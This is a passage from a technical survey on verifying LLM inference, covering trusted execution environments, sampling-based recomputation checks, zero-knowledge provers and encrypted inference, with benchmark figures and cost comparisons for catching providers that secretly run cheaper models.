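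This explains why results vary so much. On a single B200, the standard version of a common inference program lost about 35–39% of its performance, while a patched version that recorded its commands lost less than 1%. The H100 results may also partly reflect untuned software, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the causes.

Sending data to the GPU matters less. The encrypted connection carries about 10 GB per second, so loading the 26 GB of LLaMA 2-13B would take under three seconds, and the server does this only once. Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, which is why eight GPUs lost more performance than four did. Training involves much more of this traffic, and Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% loss on eight GPUs.

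Even the largest of these overheads is small compared with that of encrypted computation. The claim of near-native speed seems justified for tuned software on the newest chips, but it still needs confirmation from someone who doesn't sell the chips or services based on them.

### A secret test for a secret model

TEEs can also help an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The zero-knowledge evaluations described earlier keep the developer's weights secret, but not the auditor's test questions.

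Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both secrets into a TEE. The protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can have another TEE quantize it. An attestation then links the hash of the small version to the hash of the original.
2. The auditor and the developer each check the TEE's report and send their secrets to it in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall score, together with an attestation that links this score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.
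3. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the log. The user receives the answer with an attestation that ties it to the audited model and its score.

A user who gets a dangerous answer could therefore show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, and a four-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations:

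| | Enclave, 4 cores | Same model, 4 cores, no enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU run, mostly because it used an ordinary processor. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required renting a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the newer speed tests suggest it could be lower still.

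The model's MMLU score was about the same with and without the enclave, so it scored lower than in the GPU run mainly because of quantization and a shorter context. Quantization is a problem for the first stage of the protocol. If the auditor tests a quantized version and users receive the original, the attestation shows that the quantized version was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Confidential GPUs with enough memory would let the auditor test the original.

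Both parties also have to trust the TEE's maker, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, which would make a false score less likely because all the TEEs would have to produce the same score. But each additional TEE would hold the weights and the questions, and a single compromised one could leak them.

### Fourth place in an expert ranking

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and formal verification ninth. Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior specialists, then held a workshop where 14 people scored the candidate priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out.

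Neither approach appears on a second list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which was based also on the effort required and how much others were already doing. Confidential computing may have been left off because it is difficult, because companies are already investing in it, or both.

Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a security company that sells testing and audits to AI developers, and two of the three are co-founders who own shares. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, and that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular and Anthropic also wrote the white paper on confidential inference together, when Irregular was called Pattern Labs. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs that these interests had influenced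 the recommendations.

With so few people scoring, a gap of five places may not mean much. They were also asked how important each kind of work is for AI security, not whether a TEE or a machine-checked proof gives the stronger guarantee.

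## The case for sampling and recomputation instead of full proofs

Users of attested hardware have to trust a chipmaker, and a zero-knowledge proof of a whole answer takes far more computation than generating the answer. Supporters of sampling prefer a check that takes little computation and catches most cheating, even if it can't rule out all of it. A provider who swaps models to save money has to do it often, because one swapped answer saves very little. An auditor can therefore miss most of the swapped answers and still catch the provider.

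Suppose that a fraction s of the work is bad and the auditor checks k pieces at random. Each check misses the bad work with probability 1 − s, so the auditor finds at least one bad piece with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If 10% of the answers are bad, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding at least one bad answer. They are about as likely to find one among a billion answers as among ten thousand. If only 1% of the answers are bad, the chance falls to 36%, and the auditor needs 459 checks to reach 99%.

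Even a small chance of detection can deter a provider from cheating. If cheating saves one cent per answer and the auditor catches 1% of the bad answers, any penalty above one dollar makes cheating unprofitable on average. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* and suggest that users could pay only for answers that pass a check.

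The formula assumes that the provider cannot predict which pieces the auditor will check, and that the auditor can recognise a bad piece. Recognising one is difficult because two honest machines can produce different numbers for the same computation.

### Rerunning a finished answer

An auditor who has the weights can run a single prefill pass over the prompt and the finished answer, like the pass DeepProve certifies, to get the logits and activations at every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, so checking an answer takes less work than generating it.

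In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, and the auditor compares them with those from the rerun. According to Song, the record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC applies one error threshold to all models. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, say this makes it miss small changes such as quantization.

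Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the provider and auditor both know. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The auditor then measures how far the provider's short list is from the one computed in the rerun. Two output tokens were enough to detect a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The hardest test was detecting an 8-bit KV cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the provider used A100 GPUs and the auditor used H200s. For the same accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

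Such fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the right model over it once. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the savings, since the provider still has to run the right model. But they estimate that a pass over a finished text is several times faster than writing it token by token, so the provider could still save money.

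Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Most servers pick a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the auditor start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers. The auditor then calculates

gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c),

where v is the token the auditor would have chosen, c is the token the provider reported, T is the temperature and g is the random number for each token.

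Suppose T is 1, "New" has a logit of 3.0 and a random number of 0.2, and "Queens" has 2.5 and 1.1. The totals are 3.2 and 3.6, so the auditor expects "Queens". The gap is zero if the provider reports "Queens" and 0.4 if it reports "New". Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so an honest provider's reports rarely show a gap, and those gaps are mostly small. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens to distinguish a wrong model from rounding differences.

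Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million output tokens per set-up. The honest set-ups differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and inference software. The dishonest ones used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The detection scores cover only thresholds at which the test wrongly flags at most 1% of honest batches.

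Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for the two smaller models. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest A100 and H200 machines differed so much that the standard test could not detect the change in sampling temperature, though it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. One honest implementation of this model deviated about as much as an 8-bit cache did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. Someone therefore has to decide which deviations count as cheating. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also fairly high for an accusation of fraud, since an auditor who tests 1,000 honest batches will flag about ten.

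An auditor without the seed can measure how surprising the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization. Customers of open-weight models can instead request greedy decoding, which needs no seed, but a provider could run the right model only for those requests.

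### Two servers and a referee

Suppose the hospital sends the same request to two providers and gets different answers. A referee with little computing power can find out which one is wrong if both providers commit to their intermediate results.

If the computation has 1,048,576 steps, the referee first compares the two providers' results after step 524,288. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Each comparison halves the range, so after 20 rounds a single step remains, and the providers agree on its input but not on its output. The referee carries out that step and rejects the provider whose output is wrong. Anchuri and colleagues describe such a protocol for neural networks. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum already settle disputes this way.

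The hospital needs only one of the two providers to be honest, and it doesn't have to know which one. If both cheat in the same way, their answers agree and the referee never steps in. The hospital also pays for the computation twice.

Rounding is a problem here too, because it can make two honest providers get different results. Verde, a 2025 system, solves this with software that fixes the order of operations, so honest results match exactly. Song reports that this software slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58–98%.

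### Random paths through the network

The main protocol by Anchuri and colleagues needs only one provider, and the verifier does not have to run the model:

1. The provider runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations and sends the root with the answer. It has already published a commitment to the weights.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
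3. The verifier recalculates the neuron from its inputs and weights and compares the result with the value the provider revealed.
4. The verifier picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check one layer down, until the path reaches the prompt.

A path of connected neurons visits every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change. Checking unconnected neurons would be simpler, but in the experiments the discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, whereas full proofs take minutes.

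Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on two versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and on the language model Llama-2-7B. One classifier had learned to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Both recognised dogs well, but their activations differed measurably on 3,522 pictures of dogs. The team also tried three ways of forging activations that would fit the committed weights but lead to a wrong answer. In one, the attacker swapped the most and least likely tokens and then adjusted the activations to match. None of the three succeeded on any of the millions of paths tested.

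These results support only the claim that the method catches a provider who runs a substantially different model. A provider who can forge anything could concentrate the error in a single neuron. In a layer of 5,120 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 5,120 chance of passing through that neuron, so the verifier would need about 23,600 paths for a 99% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting against arbitrary cheating with language models.

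In theory, the test never rejects an honest provider, but a verifier who adds the terms in a different order will get a slightly different sum, so the check needs some tolerance. The test also exposes real weights, 5,120 of them for a neuron with 5,120 inputs, and repeated audits expose more.

### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Encrypted computation hides the prompt from the server but does not stop the server from running a cheaper model than the one promised. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the secrecy of the prompt to check whether the server ran the promised model.

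The user inserts a few test tokens, for example three, at random positions in the prompt. A modified attention mask stops the test tokens and the real prompt from influencing each other. A trusted party has already calculated the correct logits for many sets of test tokens. The server sees only encrypted tokens, so it cannot tell which ones are tests and has to process all of them properly. The user decrypts the result and compares the logits at the test positions with the trusted party's.

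With a prompt of 100 tokens, the server has a 1 in 176,851 chance of guessing all three positions. But it can also skip tokens at random. If it processes only half of the tokens, it keeps all three test tokens with a probability of about one in eight, as given by the detection formula for s = 0.5 and k = 3. If it skips a single token, it passes 97% of the time but saves very little work.

Pal and colleagues compared logits from several Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. Changing only the batch size produced a total difference of at most 10.9 between two sets of logits. Loading the model in 8-bit precision produced a difference of at least 3,499, and a single step of fine-tuning produced at least 471. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates these cases with no false alarms. These runs were unencrypted, and the approximations in encrypted inference could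 move honest results further from the reference values.

### What the verifier has to hold

The cheapest methods are of little use to someone who buys access to a closed model:

| Method | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The weights, the full context and the provider's fingerprints |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the full context, the seed and the sampling procedure |
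| Refereed recomputation | Several providers with the same model, at least one of them honest |
| Random paths | A commitment to the weights, the full context and permission to see some of the weights |
| Test tokens | Encrypted inference and trusted reference values for a public model |
| FlashProve-Next | A commitment to the model, the request, the reply and a proof |

The full context includes the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, which providers usually keep secret. Without these, a customer could not rerun a closed model's answer exactly, even with a copy of the weights, but the model's owner can. Karvonen and colleagues recommend their method to developers who want to check their own traffic, where it could reveal faults like those at Anthropic in 2025. An owner could also use it to check a cloud company that runs its model.

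### Proving a random sample in zero knowledge

FlashProve-Next, an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026 with Song as its only author, attempts to give customers of closed models the benefits of sampling. The provider first commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It then runs the model as usual and records the inputs and outputs of the model's main operations. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of the operations is correct.

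The proof covers the floating-point computation that produced the answer, not an integer substitute. Each check starts from the inputs the server recorded, so rounding errors do not build up from one layer to the next. The rounding error the proof allows for each operation depends on that operation's inputs.

Song divides the work into three pools: processing the prompt, computing the answer and choosing its tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, computing the answer is about 5% of the work. If all the work were in a single pool, a provider could compute the whole answer with a cheap model and stay below the threshold.

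By default, the proof samples 105 pieces from each pool. If half the work is bad, seven samples would detect it with 99% probability. The proof needs many more because the Fiat–Shamir method lets the provider retry in private until the sample avoids the bad pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service, so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is within his limit of 2⁻⁴⁰. If an outsider supplies the randomness after the provider has committed, 51 samples per pool are enough for a weaker guarantee.

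The guarantee applies only when at least half the work in a pool is bad, so it does not cover the provider mentioned earlier who skips just under half of every reply. The sampling is stricter than the guarantee, because one bad piece in the sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of a pool is bad, the probability that all 105 samples miss it is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2 in 10³¹, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly all fail. Smaller cheats are a greater worry, because a provider with 10% bad work in one pool would need about 64,000 attempts, which could be quick if each takes only a few hashes.

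Song replies that realistic cheats spoil much more than half of the work. He tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with six prompts:

| Cheat | Bad work, each piece judged separately | Bad work under Song's final rule |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | 82% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 68% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 68% | 100% |
| Skipping every other layer | 23% | 97% |
| The same, with zeros recorded for the skipped layers | 0.01% | 99% |
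| Attention limited to a window of 16 tokens | 8% | 100% |

A provider can record zeros and pass the check without doing the work, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Under the final rule, a piece also counts as bad if something is wrong in the steps shortly before it. Song's reply depends on this rule for the last three cheats in the table. For the cheat that uses zeros, his text gives 38% instead of 99%, which would be below the default threshold.

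The rule looks back only three steps because going further would make the proof take much more computation. A provider could therefore set the early part of a long context to zero from some layer onwards. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, with only about 4% of the work counted as bad. He excludes it from his guarantee as too exotic because a provider would do it only to fool his system, but that is a weak reason when providers can make money by fooling it.

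False alarms were rare in Song's tests, but they depended on the software settings. None of 392,928 pieces from two small models exceeded the tolerance, nor did any of about 1.85 million pieces from five models on newer hardware. But with PyTorch's default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 honest results from two of the matrix multiplications in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded it. An honest provider would have to change those settings, and the changes needed to meet Song's tolerances slowed the server by 1–3% in his test.

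The largest model Song has tested proofs on with a full set of samples has 0.6 billion parameters. A test with a four-billion-parameter model used only six samples. Proving a reply from the smaller model took about 100 times as long as generating it, so he suggests proving a random 1% of replies. If a provider cheated on one reply in ten and every proof of a bad reply failed, an auditor would have a 99% chance of catching the provider after about 4,400 replies.

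## Whether cryptography can be made cheap enough for modern models

Song proves only a sample of replies because proving takes so much computation, which is also the main objection to every other zero-knowledge system and to computing on encrypted data. Sceptics quote estimates of more than two weeks for a single long answer. Optimists reply that the best prover of 2024 handled about 2.6 tokens per second, while one published in November 2026 handles 110 on a model that does about as much arithmetic per token. Both claims start from real measurements, and much of the disagreement is about what people count and what they compare it with.

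### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

The fast prover is FlashProve, an open-source prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Song's FlashProve-Next is a different system. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover for open models of around 30 billion parameters. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but labels its product alpha, meaning an early test version.

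| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Tokens per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | one A100 | 803 s | 2.6 | its developers |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-7B, one of 32 layers | 2,048 | one A100 | 47.8 s | about 1.3 for all layers | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | probably 32 | CPU server | 21.8 s | 1.5 | its developers |
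| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | whole sequence | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | 2.9 | its developers |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | whole sequence | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 1.4 | its developers |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 512 | CPU server | 1,615 s | 0.3 | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 | one H100 | 223 s | 110 | Anthropic |
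| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 44 | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 41 | Solberg |
| Attestable (alpha) | Gemma 4 31B | about 16,000 | one H100 | not given | 53 | the vendor |

Solberg divides the time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses, so that the figures are easier to compare. This gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as an A100, and they run at a higher clock speed. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, but FlashProve hides them and is about as fast.

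FlashProve's gain over other recent systems can be even larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier prover, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of GPU time.

FlashProve reaches the rate of nine seconds per request by proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes, so a customer waits much longer than nine seconds. The customer then downloads an 18.78 MB proof and checks it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but checking every token of the reply made no measurable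 difference to the speed, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (2026).

Attestable's claim was hard to believe when the next best figures were a few tokens per second. By Solberg's measure, it comes to about 0.61 picoseconds, in line with the two systems whose code is public. That makes the claim plausible but does not confirm it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable's announcement does not name the proof system or include a soundness analysis. A fast prover with weak soundness would produce the same speed figures.

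Xia and colleagues are the only group in the table that measured other people's systems. They ran DeepProve on 24 processor threads and got 57.1 tokens per minute for a 512-token input, compared with the 64 its developers report for this setting. The measured rate appears to exclude the work DeepProve does before its proving timer starts, when it runs the integer model and records the intermediate values. That work took 67% of the total time in this test. From start to finish, the proof took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute.

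### Eighteen days or thirteen minutes

Sun and colleagues' figure of 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens comes to 0.39 seconds per token. Others have used the same measurement to show that a long answer would take weeks. Suppose a model writes an answer of 2,000 tokens. If the provider proves a new pass through the network for every token, and each pass takes 803 seconds, the total is

2,000 × 803 s ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18.6 days.

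Proving a single pass over the finished text instead, as DeepProve does, takes about 13 minutes. The larger figure was fair for zkLLM, but it overstates the time newer systems take, because they don't need to repeat the pass.

*TopLoc* (2025), the paper on the fingerprinting method, estimates that a proof for 2,000 tokens would take even longer, with 23 days to generate it and 18 to validate it. These figures may come from multiplying two of zkLLM's published times by 2,000. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove a pass, which would give 22.8 and 18.6 days. If so, the estimate contains two mistakes. The provider commits to the weights only once, and the 803 seconds are the prover's time rather than the verifier's. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds in most systems.

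### Slower than what?

Xia and colleagues found zkLLM 249 times slower than plain execution for a prompt of 2,048 tokens and 341 times slower for 1,024. The proof in this comparison covers one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, but the plain run seems to cover more. For 2,048 tokens, zkLLM took 47.8 seconds, which implies that the plain run took 0.19 seconds. One layer has about 200 million weights, so processing 2,048 tokens takes about 0.8 trillion operations. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and would need only about three milliseconds. A time of 0.19 seconds is realistic for all 32 layers.

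If the plain run covered the whole model, the proof should cover it too. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, which would make zkLLM about 8,000 times slower than plain execution. Their version differed from the original in several ways, including a slower card and artificial weights. The zkLLM developers' own figures also suggest a slowdown in the thousands, since they took 803 seconds to prove a pass that an A100 needs at least 0.17 seconds to run. The published slowdown of about 250 to 340 times is therefore probably too low.

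The new systems have much smaller overheads. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as standard software running an 8-bit version. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common inference program, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

Solberg's test requests contained only 16 generated tokens, so these ratios mostly compare proving with reading a prompt. A model takes much longer per token to write than to read, while the proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. Suppose the 4,096 tokens consist of a prompt of 2,096 and an answer of 2,000. At the speeds Solberg reports, a GPU serving one user takes about 75 seconds to write the answer, so the 92.5-second proof takes 1.2 times as long. If the GPU serves 32 users at once, each answer uses about five seconds of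 GPU time, and the proof takes about 17 times as long as that.

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and the three set-ups that Solberg tested with this model cost $11 to $17 per million tokens. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions and gets 1,000 tokens for each could have every answer proven for less than $20. A provider would find it much harder to prove all its traffic. With an overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving even 1% of requests would add 72–94% to the service's GPU time, and proving one in a thousand would add 7–9%.

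Proving only a sample of the operations in each reply is not necessarily faster than proving all of them. Song needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove 153 sampled pieces for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, because the proof has to reproduce floating-point rounding. Sable proves every operation of a model 50 times as large in a fifth of that time, but only for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic.

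The new provers gain some of their speed by using this integer version, which is slightly worse than the original model. Its perplexity is 8.3% higher, and it correctly answers 81.8% of the questions on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, instead of 83.2%. Solberg found that storing queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove about a third of the gap in perplexity. The proof would then take an estimated 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long for 16,384.

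### Where a prover spends its time

AI chips are fast because they multiply small numbers, usually of 8 or 16 bits. zkLLM calculates modulo a prime of about 256 bits. Each number fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them by the ordinary method takes 64 smaller multiplications, followed by a division by the prime. Provers like zkLLM's also leave the chip's matrix units idle.

FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime and Sable a 31-bit one, which probably explains much of their speed. Small primes make the proof harder to get right. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about half a billion, and Sable's prime is only about two billion. If a sum exceeded the prime, it would wrap around, and a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong result as correct. Solberg therefore had to prove for every kind of operation that this cannot happen.

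Intermediate values also add a lot of work for the prover. A server that runs a model can discard most of them after each layer, but a prover has to account for all of them. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model, and performs 720 billion table lookups. These numbers do not fit in memory, so the prover handles one layer at a time and recomputes many values when it needs them.

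Commitments add to this, because the prover has to encode and hash the data or turn it into points on an elliptic curve. Committing to the weights hardly matters in the long run. FlashProve spends 39 minutes on it, but can then serve about 16 million requests. However, the prover has to repeatedly prove what the committed values are.

Xia and colleagues found that which of these steps takes the longest depends on the system and the length of the input. In zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, proving committed values took 36% of the time, more than any other step. With 2,048 tokens, calculating the intermediate values took 44%. In a test of one transformer block with another prover, sumcheck took over 80%.

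The proving work that concerns the weights does not grow with the length of the input. In VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, this work took about 11.5 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the work for intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Proving several requests together spreads the fixed work across them. Sable proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 2.7 times the time it needs for one.

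Memory often determines whether a proof can run. DeepProve needed 60 GB of ordinary memory for 64 tokens of its small Gemma model and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, and Xia and colleagues could not get it to run a seven-billion-parameter model. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 45 GB of GPU memory, too much for a 40 GB card. FlashProve runs on a single 80 GB GPU but also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory. By contrast, moving data took at most 8% of the time in the cases Xia and colleagues measured.

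Careful programming can make the cryptography faster. Solberg reduced the time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds by recording the GPU commands for one layer and replaying them for the others, much as Asad and Grunseid did to speed up confidential GPUs. But not every optimization helps. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should each have made it faster, but two made it slower, and the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

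### An hour for a hundred encrypted tokens

Pal and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the fastest methods of private inference are typically faster than zero-knowledge proofs. If private inference means computing on encrypted data, the new zero-knowledge provers are now faster.

Park and colleagues' encrypted version of Llama-2-7B takes 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds for each token of the answer, on eight RTX 4090 GPUs. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes

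85 + 100 × 33 = 3,385 seconds, or about 56 minutes.

This is for a 4,096-token prompt in which only the last 128 tokens are encrypted. Without encryption, Solberg's GPU generates 100 tokens in about four seconds with a model more than four times as large.

The overhead per token is larger than the waiting time suggests because eight GPUs run at once, using a total of 264 GPU-seconds per token. Producing an unencrypted token for a single user consists mostly of reading the model's weights, about 14 GB, which one of these GPUs can do in roughly 14 milliseconds. The encrypted version therefore uses about 19,000 times as much GPU time, the same order of magnitude as Al Badawi and colleagues' estimate of 10,000.

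Most earlier work on encrypted transformers used BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters that classifies text and does not write answers. The NEXUS paper reports 37.3 seconds for one pass on GPUs, and the THOR paper reports 10.4 minutes for 128 tokens on a single GPU. Both systems use FHE. A gap this wide for the same model suggests that the two papers measured different things, so neither figure can safely be used to estimate what larger models would need.

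MPC systems can handle larger models, but their security depends on assumptions about who colludes. PUMA divides the work among three servers, and BumbleBee divides it between the user and the model's owner. SIGMA uses two servers with GPUs and relies on secret keys that someone prepares in advance.

| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Time for one token or pass | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
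| Park and colleagues | FHE | Llama-2-7B, 128 of 4,096 tokens encrypted | eight RTX 4090 | 33 s, after 85 s for the prompt | 56 minutes |
| NEXUS | FHE | BERT-base | GPUs | 37.3 s | does not write text |
| THOR | FHE | BERT-base, 128 tokens | one GPU | 10.4 minutes | does not write text |
| PUMA | MPC, three servers | LLaMA-7B | CPUs | about 5 minutes | about 8 hours |
| BumbleBee | MPC, two parties | LLaMA-7B | CPUs | about 14 minutes | about 23 hours |
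| SIGMA | MPC, two servers | Llama-2-13B, 128 tokens | GPUs | about 40 s, without preparation | about 67 minutes |

The systems' own developers reported all the times for a single token or pass. The last column multiplies these times by 100, which assumes that later tokens take as long as the first. For SIGMA, this means repeating the whole pass for each token, so a version that stored the attention keys and values of earlier tokens might be faster.

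With MPC, the network can be as much of a problem as the computation. NEXUS exchanges 164 MB for one pass through BERT-base, which its developers say is 53.6 times less than BumbleBee and 372.5 times less than BOLT, another two-party system. That puts BumbleBee at about 8.8 GB and BOLT at about 61 GB to classify one short text. Sending the data alone over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 70 seconds for BumbleBee and eight minutes for BOLT. Servers in the same data centre have faster connections, but placing them together makes it less convincing to assume that they do not collude.

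FHE needs little communication but a lot of memory and arithmetic. With Fan and colleagues' 37 levels, and assuming 40 bits per level, a CKKS ciphertext of 32,768 numbers takes about 24 MB. The same numbers in 16-bit format would take 64 KB, about 370 times less. Bootstrapping repeatedly processes ciphertexts of this size. This is also why public tokens make such a difference in Park and colleagues' system.

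### What dedicated chips have shown

Many researchers hope that specialized hardware will speed up cryptography as GPUs sped up neural networks. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for accelerating zero-knowledge proofs. Some of the reported gains are very large. PipeSC, a chip design for sumcheck, is up to 2,756 times as fast as software on an ordinary processor, but only about five times as fast as a GPU system.

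Few of the designs suit the provers in the table above. Nine of the 20 mainly speed up sums of many elliptic-curve points, a finite-field version of the Fourier transform, or both. Provers for large language models rely more on sumcheck and lookup tables, and none of the designs was built around lookups for a network's non-linear functions. Only three of the teams tested their designs on neural networks, all of them image-recognition networks far smaller than a language model. One of those three tests was a simulation of a chip that had not been built.

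Speeding up one part of a proof speeds up the whole proof by less. Chimera, a system that uses a GPU together with a processor, makes sumcheck about eight times faster but the full proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. If sumcheck takes 40% of the proving time and becomes eight times faster, the total falls to 60% + 5% = 65% of the original, which makes the proof about 1.5 times faster. Even a chip that ran sumcheck instantly would make the proof less than 1.7 times faster.

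A special-purpose chip may also be out of date before it is finished, since proof systems have moved within a few years from 256-bit primes to small ones and from elliptic curves to hashes. Xia and colleagues see this as a reason to use programmable designs or the AI chips that providers already own. MORPH ran the Fourier-type operation up to ten times as fast on Google's TPU as on a GPU. TensorZKP used a GPU's matrix units and was 36 times as fast as a version that used only its general-purpose cores. Neither team reported results on a neural network. For language models, Sable and FlashProve have so far achieved more on standard GPUs than any special-purpose chip has.

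Intel demonstrated a chip called Heracles in early 2026 and reported that it was roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as a server processor at basic operations on encrypted data. This speedup can't be applied directly to Park and colleagues' 56 minutes, because they already use GPUs, which are much faster than server processors at this kind of work, and because Intel's figure is for basic operations rather than a whole model.

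### Long contexts, larger models and training

FlashProve's model is large, but it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which the hospital's letter and instructions could easily exceed. Attestable's limit of about 16,000 tokens is one sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can accept, as noze notes. Sable handled 16,384 tokens but ran out of GPU memory at around 32,000.

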